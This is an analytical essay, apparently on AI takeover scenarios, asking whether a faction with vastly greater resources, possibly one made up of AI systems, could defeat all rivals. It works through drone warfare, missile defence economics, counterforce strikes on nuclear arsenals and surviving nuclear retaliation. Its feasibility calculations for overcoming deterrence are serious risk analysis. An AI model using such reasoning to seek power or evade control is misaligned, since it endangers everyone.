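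- **Operation Desert Storm, 1991.** An American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army with very few losses. Biddle attributes this to Iraqi mistakes, such as poor positions and weak defences, which the coalition's advanced weapons could then punish.

In *Transformation*, a favourable review, Owens (2006) reports that Biddle's theory also did better than its rivals in statistical tests and computer simulations. But Owens objects that Germany lost both world wars, even though most military historians think its army fought more skilfully than its opponents in both. Operation Michael was a brilliant success by the standards of 1918, but Germany surrendered less than eight months later. A richer side can lose battles to a more skilful enemy and still win the war, because it can replace its losses and try again.

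Biddle's evidence also comes from conflicts in which neither side had more than a few times the other's resources. Good use of cover could make a defender several times as effective, which matters far more at odds of 3 to 1 than at 100 to 1.

Automation could also supply the skill that the modern system demands. Biddle thinks many states fail to adopt this system because it is complicated and politically awkward. For example, a dictator may not want junior officers who make their own decisions. A faction that could copy one excellent AI commander into every squad would have less trouble with training, and it might not worry about mutiny if it trusted its robots. Rivals with good AI could do the same, so this advantage would last only as long as the faction's lead in military AI.

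### The Second World War as a production contest

According to economic historian Mark Harrison's *The Economics of World War II* (1998), the Allies' combined GDP was about twice that of the Axis in 1942 and about three times in 1944. Between 1942 and 1944, the Allies built roughly three times as many combat aircraft as the Axis and more than four times as many tanks.

In Harrison's account, skill and surprise were important early in the war, when Germany and Japan won a series of quick victories before their richer enemies had mobilised. Those victories did not end the war, so the Allies had time to turn their larger economies into larger forces, which the Axis could not effectively counter.

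An R of only 2 or 3 was therefore enough to defeat and occupy two industrial great powers, but victory was slow and came with heavy losses. Under the square law, a side with three times the numbers and equal quality loses 6 percent of its force while destroying the other. In reality, the Soviet Union alone lost more soldiers than Germany did, and the war lasted more than three years after the United States joined it.

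Harrison's figures also show that a country can build more weapons than an enemy with a larger GDP. In 1942, after losing much of its territory, the Soviet Union had about two-thirds of Germany's GDP. It built far more tanks and aircraft than Germany because it put a larger share of its economy into the war and mass-produced a few simple designs.

Converting an economy to war production can take years. The United States raised military spending from about 2 percent of national income in 1940 to 42 percent in 1943, which supports the premise that a rich industrial country can turn its output into usable force. That was remarkably fast for a whole economy, but it still took three years, even though American factories already made cars, engines and aircraft similar to what the army needed.

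### The record of unequal wars

Poorer sides have nevertheless won many wars. The best-known count comes from the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, who published *How the Weak Win Wars* as an article in 2001 and expanded it into a book in 2005. He examined about 200 conflicts since 1800 between very unequal opponents. In the article, the stronger side won 71 percent of them, but its success rate fell steadily:

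| Period | Wars won by the stronger side |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% |
| 1950–1998 | 45% |

Arreguín-Toft multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's product because a great power has commitments elsewhere. He included a conflict if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's, which is a ratio of 10 to 1 before halving. Because this ratio compares products, a country with 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers would qualify. His cutoff also ignores wealth and technology. The record therefore covers many wars in which the stronger side's R was far below 10, the bottom of the 10-to-100 range.

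He argues that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. He calls a strategy direct if it targets the enemy's armed forces and indirect if it targets the enemy's will to fight, as guerrilla war does. The stronger side won 76 percent of the time when both used the same kind, but the weaker side won 63 percent of the time when they used opposite kinds. Guerrillas who avoid battle prolong a war, and a great power that expected a quick win loses patience. On this account, strong countries have done worse since 1950 because more of their opponents learned to fight indirectly.

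Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found a similar decline. Governments won about 80 percent of them before the First World War and about 40 percent afterwards. They blame mechanisation. Armies that lived off the countryside had to deal with local people every day, and so learned who the rebels were. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and are supplied from a distant base learn much less.

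The outcome of a war also depends on its aims. In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), Patricia Sullivan looked at major powers' military interventions since 1945. The powers did well when force alone could achieve the aim, such as removing a government or seizing territory, but worse when success required people to change their behaviour.

These studies count wars, so they show how often stronger sides fail but not how that rate changes as R rises from 3 to 10 to 100. Like Beckley's tests, they also leave out rivals that gave in without fighting.

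### Vietnam and Afghanistan

The United States lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite larger economic advantages. Its economy was several hundred times the size of North Vietnam's in the late 1960s and about a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's in 2010.

The United States committed only a small part of its economy to either war. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the war in Vietnam cost 2.3 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year, and the war in Afghanistan 0.7 percent. If the American economy was 300 times the size of North Vietnam's, 2.3 percent of it was still about seven times North Vietnam's entire output. The 0.7 percent spent in Afghanistan was also about seven times that country's output. North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese help, but limited commitment can't fully explain the outcomes, because the part the United States did commit was enough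 to outspend the enemy several times over.

In Vietnam and Afghanistan, geography and politics kept part of the enemy out of American reach. American ground forces did not invade North Vietnam, partly because China might have joined the war, and the Taliban could retreat into Pakistan. A faction fighting the rest of the world would face every possible foreign backer from the start. If it defeated them all, insurgents would have no friendly state left to supply or shelter them.

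Defeating the enemy's regular forces was rarely the hardest part of these wars. The Taliban government fell within about two months in 2001, but over the next twenty years its opponents failed to keep it from returning. These wars are therefore stronger evidence about how hard it is to hold territory after a victory than about whether a much richer faction can defeat conventional armies.

### Whether the same limits would bind an automated army

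About 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam and 2,400 in Afghanistan, and the deaths helped turn the public against both wars. With an army of robots, a faction would avoid such deaths and could stay as long as it kept paying for replacements. If it built ten times as many machines as its enemies, it could lose nine for each one it destroyed and still outnumber them by a growing ratio.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that autonomous weapons would let an aggressor attack without endangering its own soldiers, which would reduce scrutiny at home. This is plausible, but there is some evidence that casualties aren't the public's only concern. A RAND dissertation, *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), surveyed Russians about their support for a hypothetical military intervention. The use of robotic technology made no significant difference to their support, while moral arguments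 had the largest effect. A survey about an imagined war can't settle how people would react to a long, real one. A faction that had seized power or consisted of AI systems also might not need public support.

Whether the faction showed restraint would depend on its goals, and robot labour would remove the economic reason for sparing a conquered people. Arreguín-Toft classes deliberate attacks on civilians as an indirect strategy, which strong states have sometimes used to defeat guerrillas. An unrestrained faction might therefore avoid the mismatch between direct attack and guerrilla resistance that he blames for many strong states' defeats. But its brutality could also lead people who would otherwise have surrendered to keep fighting.

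Automation would remove the loss of soldiers' lives as a reason to give up, but it might not help an army tell fighters from civilians. On Lyall and Wilson's account, a fully robotic army might be the extreme case of a force that knows nobody in the villages it patrols. Yet robots that have cameras on every street, speak the local language and compare millions of records could learn far more than soldiers in armoured vehicles. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

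### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a test of large numbers of cheap machines. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and that forecasts for 2025 exceeded 4.5 million. In an opinion essay, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) cites President Volodymyr Zelensky as expecting ten million in 2026. People still fly most of these drones remotely, but Ukraine's defence ministry reports that some models can finish a mission after losing contact with the operator.

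A small attack drone steered through a video headset costs roughly $500. At that price, 4.5 million of them would cost $2.3 billion, or less than 3 percent of Ukraine's military spending in 2025. Larger drones cost far more but can still be much cheaper than their targets. A $300,000 drone boat can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Ukraine used such boats together with antiship missiles to sink 13 Russian ships in two years.

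According to Ukrainian figures cited by Ferguson, drones made more than 800,000 successful strikes in 2025, or one for every five or six drones built if the production forecast was right. Ferguson writes that drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties and have turned the front into a strip 20 miles wide where people often survive for only minutes. He adds that Russia can no longer advance and may be losing territory, even though its economy is about twelve times the size of Ukraine's.

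Analysts disagree about whether the war in Ukraine is a new kind of war. Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, argued that warfare there was evolving rather than undergoing a revolution. In the Saltzman Institute's summary of his case, both armies had adapted in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new equipment, so the results looked more like those of the world wars. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* also holds that people have exaggerated what drones achieved, and one RAND study notes that artillery supplied most of the massed firepower in Ukraine. However, an April 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper argued that Ukraine's innovations, taken together, amount to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural change in how armies fight.

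The share of casualties caused by drones suggests that Biddle's assessment of the equipment is out of date. His larger point still seems right, since more lethal weapons have again made both sides spread out and hide, and neither has regained the ability to advance quickly. Cheap drones have so far made it easier to stop an attack than to carry one out, which is a disadvantage for a would-be conqueror. A far richer attacker might overcome this by sending enough drones to exhaust everything the defenders have, but Russia hasn't had enough to try.

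### RAND on quantity and quality

The most detailed recent study of these questions is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and six colleagues at RAND (2026). It covers quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and attack versus defence in cyberspace.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the study's main example of quantity beating quality. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would cancel that advantage. Burdette's team suggests that nine to one is probably about the largest quality advantage anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent.

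Automation makes a larger force more affordable. An autonomous aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. Burdette's team at RAND estimates that a Chinese J-20, a modern crewed jet, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. In ScienceBlog's illustration, 950 cheap drones face 300 jets that are each nine times as good. Under the square law, the drones win with about 300 left. At RAND's price ratio, the drones would also cost a third less than the jets.

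But the example depends heavily on the square law. Under the linear law, the 300 jets destroy all the drones and still have 194 left. Lanchester intended the square law for air combat, so it may be the right choice here, but extending the result to soldiers and tanks without better evidence would be a mistake.

An attacker with a ninefold disadvantage in quality needs three times the enemy's numbers for a draw under the square law, nine times under the linear law, and about 23 times with Hartley's exponent of 0.7. If nine to one is the largest gap in quality, 10 to 100 times the enemy's numbers would be enough to win an open battle under either of Lanchester's laws, and anything above about 23 times would be enough with Hartley's exponent. A faction with the best AI would probably also have better weapons than its opponents, in which case it would need a smaller advantage in numbers.

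The weaker side would therefore do better to avoid open battle, and Burdette's team expects AI to help it hide. They describe "fog of war machines", which would coordinate decoys, send false radio traffic and move real forces while no satellite was overhead. No known method can always quickly combine data from many sensors into one reliable picture, so extra computing power would not guarantee success. But this limit concerns the hardest cases, and a searcher may need only a good approximate answer. Even with perfect analysis, the searcher can't use information that its sensors never collected.

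Cheap drones help whichever side buys them first, but once everyone has them, the side that can build the most gains the advantage. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. Ferguson, by contrast, argues that AI will strongly favour major powers because huge drone forces will depend on factories and data centres.

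### The 2026 war with Iran

At market exchange rates, the American economy is 70 to 100 times the size of Iran's, which puts the 2026 war near the top of the 10-to-100 range for a single opponent. Ferguson says the United States lost a war it should have won, though he also describes the result as a stalemate or a strategic victory for Iran. He argues that the United States relied on a small number of expensive crewed weapons and lacked large forces of drones and anti-drone defences.

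A much poorer country could resist partly because some weapons cost far less than the defenses against them. An Iranian Shahed-type attack drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. A defender who uses one Patriot for each drone spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker, enough to cancel an 80-fold advantage in wealth. Cheaper interceptors, such as the small drones that Ukraine uses, would remove most of this disadvantage, but a country has to build them in advance.

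Ferguson thinks the war would have gone very differently if the United States had been able to send tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day to search Iran's coast and destroy many more of its launchers, boats and factories. This is a guess, because nobody has operated an AI-controlled force of that size, but Ukraine's use of 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day shows that the number is feasible.

The United States had the money for such a force but hadn't turned it into weapons. In December 2025 it announced a plan to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027. That is 3 percent of what Ukraine expects to make in 2026, although the US economy is about 150 times as large. Ferguson puts China's expected output for that year at 8 to 15 million drones.

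More money alone wouldn't close the gap quickly. In August 2026, the Carnegie Endowment warned that mass-producing autonomous drones would require hugely expanding manufacturing and replacing Chinese components, for which no alternatives yet exist. Armed forces would also have to change their doctrine, organisation, training and supply systems to use the drones well, and a major war might not leave time for these changes.

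Advanced AI could shorten each of these steps by designing components, running factories and training robot soldiers in simulation. But China lags in AI by seven months on average, and American mobilisation in the 1940s took three years. Unless AI makes mobilisation at least five times faster, a leader with only a seven-month head start would still be building its new army when its rivals began building theirs.

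## Whether a richer side could stop nuclear retaliation

A rival about to lose a conventional war could still launch nuclear missiles at the faction's cities, so a would-be conqueror needs a way to destroy the missiles before launch, shoot them down in flight or survive the explosions. The figure of 10 to 100 times began as an estimate of the resource advantage needed to shoot the missiles down.

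### The arsenals

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy strikes first. Countries protect this ability by putting some missiles on submarines or trucks, which are hard to find, and others in hardened underground silos. Russia and the United States also keep many missiles ready to launch within minutes.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine countries together had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. About 4,000 of these were deployed, meaning on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

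| Country | Usable warheads | Deployed | Main delivery systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 intercontinental missiles, 13 missile submarines, 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 intercontinental missiles, 14 missile submarines, 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | 34 | 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 6 missile submarines, 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 missile submarines, 50 aircraft |
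| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 missile submarines |
| India | 190 | 12 | aircraft, land-based missiles, submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | aircraft, land-based missiles |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | aircraft, land-based missiles |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | land-based missiles |

If the United States tried to conquer the rest of the world, it would face about 6,000 usable warheads, of which about 2,200 are deployed. China would face more than 9,000. Many of these warheads could not reach the faction's home territory, but they could destroy its armies. Russia has almost 1,800 warheads for shorter-range weapons and could use them against robot troops on Russian soil, where a missile shield over the faction's cities would not protect them.

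### A calculation that gives 10 to 100

Suppose that rivals launch *N* warheads and the faction fires *k* interceptors at each of them. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability *p*. If the interceptors succeed or fail independently of one another, the expected number of warheads that get through is:

*N*(1 − *p*)^*k*

The table shows how many interceptors each warhead requires when rivals launch 1,000:

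| Chance that one interceptor succeeds | Interceptors per warhead, for about one expected to get through | Interceptors per warhead, for a 99 percent chance that none get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 | 17 |
| 80 percent | 5 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 3 | 5 |

If the defence fired ten interceptors at each warhead and each interceptor had a 50 percent chance of success, it would stop an average of 999 of every 1,000 warheads, but there would still be a roughly 60 percent chance of losing at least one city in a 1,000-warhead attack.

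If an interceptor costs as much as a delivered warhead and the defender needs ten interceptors per warhead, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If each warhead also travels with ten decoys that look just like it, the defender has to shoot at 11 objects instead of one, and the ratio rises to 110. Figures like 10 and 100 can arise this way, though the forum commenter may have reached them differently.

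A faction with a much larger economy could afford interceptors on this scale. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop a small North Korean attack, prices a current American long-range interceptor at about $70 million. At that price, 10,000 interceptors would cost $700 billion, less than the United States spends on its military in a year. Intercepting the decoys as well would raise the cost to $7.7 trillion, or about a quarter of American GDP. If the American economy had grown 30-fold, that would be less than 1 percent of one year's output. But the calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently and that rivals don't build more missiles, and both assumptions are doubtful.

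### Shared failures, decoys and blinded sensors

Interceptors of the same design share the same flaws. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a software error or a mistaken assumption about the enemy's warheads makes every interceptor miss. On average, at least 50 of the 1,000 warheads would then get through, however many interceptors the faction buys. To reduce that average to one, the chance of a shared failure would have to be below 0.1 percent.

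Demonstrating such a low failure rate would take about 3,000 realistic tests with no shared failures. The United States has tested its long-range system 20 times in 25 years, at $200 million to $300 million per test. A much richer faction could pay for thousands of tests and use several interceptor designs to make a shared failure less likely. But it would be testing against its own guess about what enemy warheads and decoys look like.

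Decoys are most useful in the middle of a missile's flight, because a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in the vacuum of space. This phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes for a missile going from North Korea to the United States. An attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that the defender can't find it by looking for an object that resembles a warhead. The American Physical Society notes that American intelligence agencies concluded in 1999 that Russia and China had worked on such countermeasures for decades and would probably be willing to sell them.

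Better sensors and AI might be able to tell warheads from decoys, but they could still mistake one for the other. If they dismiss 1 percent of real warheads as decoys, ten of the 1,000 get through because the defender doesn't shoot at them. The defender can avoid this by shooting at every doubtful object, but that brings back the cost of shooting at decoys.

An attacker could also blind the defence. The American system depends on a few large radars and satellites, some within reach of shorter-range missiles. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could stop radars from tracking warheads across a wide region. One supporter of the claim in the forum debates imagined thousands of backup radars. These would make direct attacks much less effective but would help less against a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which can affect every radar looking through the same part of the sky.

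### Missile defence in tests and wars

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against intercontinental missiles. They hit their targets in 11 of the 20 tests since 1999. The testers knew when the target would arrive, and any decoys were deliberately much brighter or dimmer than the warhead. No test has involved several missiles arriving together.

Even if the interceptors did as well in war as in tests, and failed independently of one another, they would give limited protection. If North Korea launched ten warheads without decoys and the United States fired four interceptors at each, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one warhead got through. The United States already has far more than 100 times North Korea's resources. It evidently hasn't turned this advantage into a reliable defence, though it has spent only a tiny part of its income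 on trying.

An American Physical Society study concludes that the system's capabilities are low and will probably remain low for the next 15 years. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the first edition's conclusion (Breaking Defense, 2022). The Pentagon's testing office is also more favourable, saying the system has shown it can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, but that is still far from a defence against Russia.

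Defences against shorter-range missiles have done better. Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80 to 90 percent of the short-range rockets it engages, and Israel's armed forces reported a similar rate against Iranian ballistic missiles in the June 2025 war. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that these results don't show that defending the whole United States would work. Intercontinental warheads arrive much faster, and the acceptable failure rate is much lower. A country can usually keep fighting if 10 percent of conventional missiles get through, but if 10 percent of 1,000 nuclear warheads got through, there would be 100 nuclear explosions.

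The 2025 war also showed how quickly a defender can use up its interceptors. According to press reports, American forces fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors in 12 days, perhaps a quarter of all they had. Robot factories could make such shortages much less likely, but only if they built the interceptors before the war, because a large nuclear attack could be over within an hour.

### The price of one more missile

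In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, proposed deploying missile defences only if they could survive an attack and if adding to them cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome them. If adding defences cost more, the other side could respond to each addition with a cheaper increase in its arsenal.

The second condition, usually called the Nitze criterion, requires a cost-exchange ratio below 1. This ratio is the amount a defender must spend to cancel one unit of the attacker's spending. In the example with 50 percent success, no decoys and equal prices, it is about 11, because for each additional warhead the defender needs ten more interceptors and must also fire slightly more at all the others.

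A much richer side can afford to fail Nitze's test. It can keep up with its rivals' missile building if:

*R* × (its share of output spent on defence ÷ their share spent on missiles) ≥ cost-exchange ratio

If both sides spend the same share of their resources, an R of 11 is enough for a ratio of 11. With ten perfect decoys per warhead, the ratio is over 100, so an R of 100 falls slightly short. The faction could make up the difference by spending a larger share, unless its rivals did the same.

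Interceptors could avoid most decoys by hitting a missile in its first three to five minutes of flight, while its engines are still burning. An early enough hit would also make all the missile's warheads fall short of their targets, although any that survived could still explode where they fell. But an interceptor has to be nearby to reach the missile in time, and for launch sites deep inside Russia or China, that in practice means it has to be in orbit. Each satellite spends most of its time too far from the launch sites, so a defender needs hundreds in orbit to keep one within range.

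The American Physical Society estimates the number of orbiting interceptors needed to engage North Korean missiles, assuming that every interceptor works:

| Attack | Slow-burning missiles | Fast-burning missiles |
|---|---|---|
| One missile | 400 | 1,600 |
| Ten missiles at once | 4,000 | 16,000 |

Stopping ten fast-burning missiles would take 16,000 interceptors if they were fired without delay, but 36,000 if commanders took 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. An AI system with authority to fire immediately could therefore cut the cost by more than half, if its owners were willing to trust it with that decision.

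The society estimates that an attacker could add a missile for about $20 million, and that the defender would then have to spend about 1,000 times as much on interceptors in orbit. If both sides spent the same share of their resources, an R of 100 would fall well short. The $20 million doesn't include the warhead, the silo or the crew, so the true ratio may be several times lower. Launch costs have also fallen sharply since the estimates the society relied on.

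The latest official estimate for a national missile shield assumes cheaper launches and still comes to $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, costed a system that would meet the aims of Golden Dome, the shield President Trump announced in 2025. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that about $743 billion would pay for keeping 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to engage ten missiles launched at once. The satellites would last only five years, so the country would have to build about 30,000 over the period. Launches make up less than 5 percent of the cost of this layer. Defense One (2026) reports that the system would cost $448 billion without the interceptors in space.

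If costs rose in proportion to the number of missiles, engaging all 324 of Russia's intercontinental missiles would take about 250,000 satellites and $24 trillion over 20 years. That is about $1.2 trillion a year, or 4 percent of current American GDP. The estimate is rough because Russia's launch sites are farther north and more spread out than North Korea's, and many of its missiles burn faster. Still, it suggests that a country could conceivably pay for a defence against today's Russian missiles without an economy 100 times richer. The harder problem is that Russia could build more missiles for far less than the extra satellites needed to stop them would cost.

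Robot factories might change this, because most of the cost is in making the satellites. If the faction could make them for a hundredth of today's price while rivals still paid $20 million per missile, a 1,000-to-1 ratio of satellite cost to missile cost would fall to 10 to 1. If rivals had similar factories, missiles would get cheaper too, and the ratio might hardly change. The argument for interception therefore depends on keeping automation from spreading, as well as on having a large economy.

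Current plans are much less ambitious than a shield against Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the head of Golden Dome, General Michael Guetlein, said in September that its priority was defending against surprise attacks on national leaders and attacks by rogue states. He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimates misunderstand the design, which the Pentagon has mostly kept secret. The first stage is due by 2028 and the second, which relies on new technologies, by 2035. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for space-based interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. Guetlein has said those interceptors won't go into production unless they are affordable.

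CBO warns that a full-scale attack by Russia or China could overwhelm even its more expensive system, and that engaging every missile isn't the same as destroying every missile (quoted in Breaking Defense). Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of a successful defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future. They led the American Physical Society's study, so their article is not independent support for it. But they and CBO agree about large attacks despite approaching the question differently.

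### Destroying the weapons before launch

A faction could manage with a much smaller missile defence if it first attacked its rivals' weapons, which is known as a counterforce attack. If the attack destroys a share *f* of them, the expected number that get through falls to *N*(1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, if it destroys 90 percent of 1,000 warheads and interceptors have a 50 percent success rate, the faction needs seven interceptors for each of the remaining 100 warheads, or 700 in total instead of 10,000.

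The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that disarming strikes on nuclear arsenals have become much more feasible. Countries have traditionally protected their arsenals by hardening them, hiding them and building more of them. Accurate weapons make hardening less useful, and better sensors make hiding more difficult. They estimate that the chance of an American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo rose from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent in 2017. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and found that it could plausibly destroy every Russian long-range nuclear weapon.

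In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued that the United States probably couldn't keep a meaningful ability to limit the damage from Chinese retaliation, because China could respond by making its forces larger and harder to find. China has since done much of what they expected. It has about 130 launchers for mobile intercontinental missiles and 320 new silos. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has only about 150 warheads for the silos, but an attacker that can't tell which silos are loaded has to destroy all of them.

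A rival may also launch its missiles before the attack arrives. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. The US Defense Department believes China's satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. An attacker could use weapons that arrive faster or give less warning, but it would have to hit hundreds of widely separated targets at almost the same time.

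Submarines are the hardest targets. Russia has 13 missile submarines, about two of which are usually in long-term repair. The other 11 carry roughly 700 warheads, so missing one submarine would leave about 60. If all 11 were at sea and the faction had a 90 percent chance of finding each one, it would have a 31 percent chance of finding them all. A 99 percent chance for each would raise that to 90 percent. In peacetime many submarines are in port, where they are easy targets, but a crisis would give Russia a reason to send them out.

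A faction facing everyone else at once would also have to find British, French and Chinese submarines. One British submarine is always at sea with about 40 warheads. Its captain has sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if Britain's government is destroyed, so killing the country's leaders wouldn't necessarily prevent retaliation.

### AI and nuclear deterrence

The disagreement over whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence is largely about finding these hidden weapons. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes underwater sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the technology would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old rate. The last of the 12 new American missile submarines would then enter service facing sensors 50 years ahead of those expected at the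 end of its working life. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and stress that technical uncertainty is very high.

Submarines are vulnerable to rapid progress in sensors because navies use the same hulls for decades. If AI sped up research tenfold, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of ordinary progress in sensors. A rival with equally good AI might know how to build a quieter submarine but still need years to build it.

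Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecast LawAI discusses, is more confident. He expects that a lead of a few years in superintelligence could be decisive even against nuclear powers, because the leading side would have better missile defences and better ways of finding submarines and mobile launchers.

In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), by contrast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would give any state enough confidence to attack a nuclear power. The attacker would have to find nearly all the hidden weapons at once, disable command systems that are isolated from ordinary networks, or build a nearly perfect missile defence. Its target could adapt in the meantime. RAND's work on machines that create false signals also supports their view, since AI could help a country hide its launchers as well as help its enemies find them.

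Both arguments are mainly about the quality of sensors, but the faction in the original claim would also have far more of them. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres. Covering them once would take 4.6 million underwater drones if each could detect a submarine within 5 kilometres, or 115 million if the range were only 1 kilometre. Ukraine expects to build ten million drones in 2026, though they are far simpler machines. An economy 30 times the size of America's could perhaps build and maintain underwater drones in such numbers, in which case abundant resources could partly substitute for a scientific breakthrough.

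This calculation leaves out several difficulties. Sound travels unevenly through water, drones need power and a way to report what they find, and submarines can hide under ice or near their own coasts, where their country's forces would destroy the drones. Rivals would also notice millions of drones spreading through the oceans, and might then build more land-based missiles, which are cheaper than submarines, or put their remaining forces on high alert.

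The sceptics' best argument is that an attacker can't rehearse a complete first strike against a real enemy. It could track submarines for months and still not know whether it could track them all in a crisis. Even if it thought it had a 95 percent chance of finding every weapon, it would be accepting a one-in-20 chance of dozens or hundreds of nuclear explosions at home. Most governments would surely refuse that risk, but a faction that expected a rival to overtake and destroy it might accept it, especially if the faction consisted of AI systems that had no cities to lose.

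### Ways around a missile shield

Ballistic missiles are only one way to deliver a nuclear weapon. The American Physical Society lists others that could bypass American defences, including cruise missiles, uncrewed underwater vehicles, short-range missiles on ships and weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit. Russia has developed some of these in response to American missile defence. In October 2025 it tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed distance of 14,000 kilometres. Kristensen and Korda think the missile, which has failed catastrophically a number of times, is probably several years from deployment.

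Each route for delivering nuclear weapons needs its own defences. The Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* found that the technology to shoot down cruise missiles already existed, but protecting the whole contiguous United States would cost at least roughly $75 billion. That is a small sum for a faction with a vastly larger economy, but the faction would have to defend every route at once, while a rival could concentrate its money on the most weakly defended one.

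A ship or a truck could also carry a nuclear weapon into the faction's territory. To prevent this, the faction might have to inspect nearly everything that crossed its borders, or cut off most trade. Robots could do the inspecting, but they would not find a weapon at the border if another country had hidden it inside the territory before the war. There is no public evidence that any country has done this, but a faction could not easily rule it out.

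The shield would also have to cover more than the faction's own territory. Rivals could threaten its allies, its overseas mines or the foreign cities it wanted to capture. If the faction values these places, destroying them is retaliation even if no warhead reaches its home.

### Surviving the attack

The boldest supporters of the claim think the faction could do without a perfect shield. In a forum exchange, one of them imagined robots able to do every industrial task, from mining ore to making chips. Factories would be spread across the whole country so that no step of production depended on one location. After a nuclear attack, radiation-resistant robots would clear the rubble and install ready-made replacement modules. People would live in bunkers and eat food grown indoors.

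By a rough calculation, a country with fast-growing industry could soon replace what a nuclear attack destroyed. According to the American Physical Society, one warhead could reduce 100 square miles of a major city to rubble. If none of the destroyed areas overlapped, 1,000 warheads would destroy about 3 percent of American land, and about 3 percent of industry if it were spread evenly over the country. If the surviving factories doubled every year, they would replace the loss in a little over two weeks. If rivals delivered all 6,000 of their usable warheads, they would destroy about 17 percent, which would take a little over three months to replace.

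These figures cover only the areas turned to rubble. Fallout would spread much farther, and explosions high above the atmosphere could damage electrical equipment across a continent. Smoke from burning cities might dim sunlight for years, a serious problem for an economy powered by solar panels. Robots could withstand more radiation than people, but their chips and power lines would need protection. The faction would have to build this protection into every factory and robot from the start, which would slow its growth.

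An opponent in the same exchange objected that a nuclear war would destroy the supply chains and food production that everyone depends on. The opponent thought that restructuring a whole country's food supply afterwards would take biotechnology that seems almost magical today. They also doubted that bunkers were an especially good use of AGI, since an AI leader could probably get more from economic and political influence than from war.

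The first objection is convincing for a country with today's economy, but it is weaker if robots have built the indoor farms and bunkers before the war, as the supporter assumed. At an illustrative $50,000 per person, bunker space for every American would cost about $17 trillion, which is more than half of current annual GDP but less than 2 percent of an economy 30 times larger. The supporter also conceded that each doubling of the economy might take months or years, so the farms and bunkers would not be ready soon after AGI arrived. People would still need to reach the bunkers in time, and moving them underground before a war would give rivals a clear warning.

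Dispersal would also reduce the number of interceptors required. If each interceptor had a 50 percent chance of success, a faction that could tolerate 100 explosions instead of one would need four interceptors per warhead instead of ten. More importantly, dispersal would offer some protection if all the interceptors failed together, while buying more of the same interceptors would not. A faction with both dispersal and interceptors would be much harder to deter than one with only one of them.

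But this protection would come late, because an industrial explosion would probably begin with existing factories, ports and power stations, many of them close to cities. If industry doubled every year, it would be eight times larger after three years, but a few hundred warheads could still cripple it if most chips came from a handful of plants. The faction would be most vulnerable during these first doublings, before it had duplicated its most important factories.

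## Moving forces across the planet and holding it

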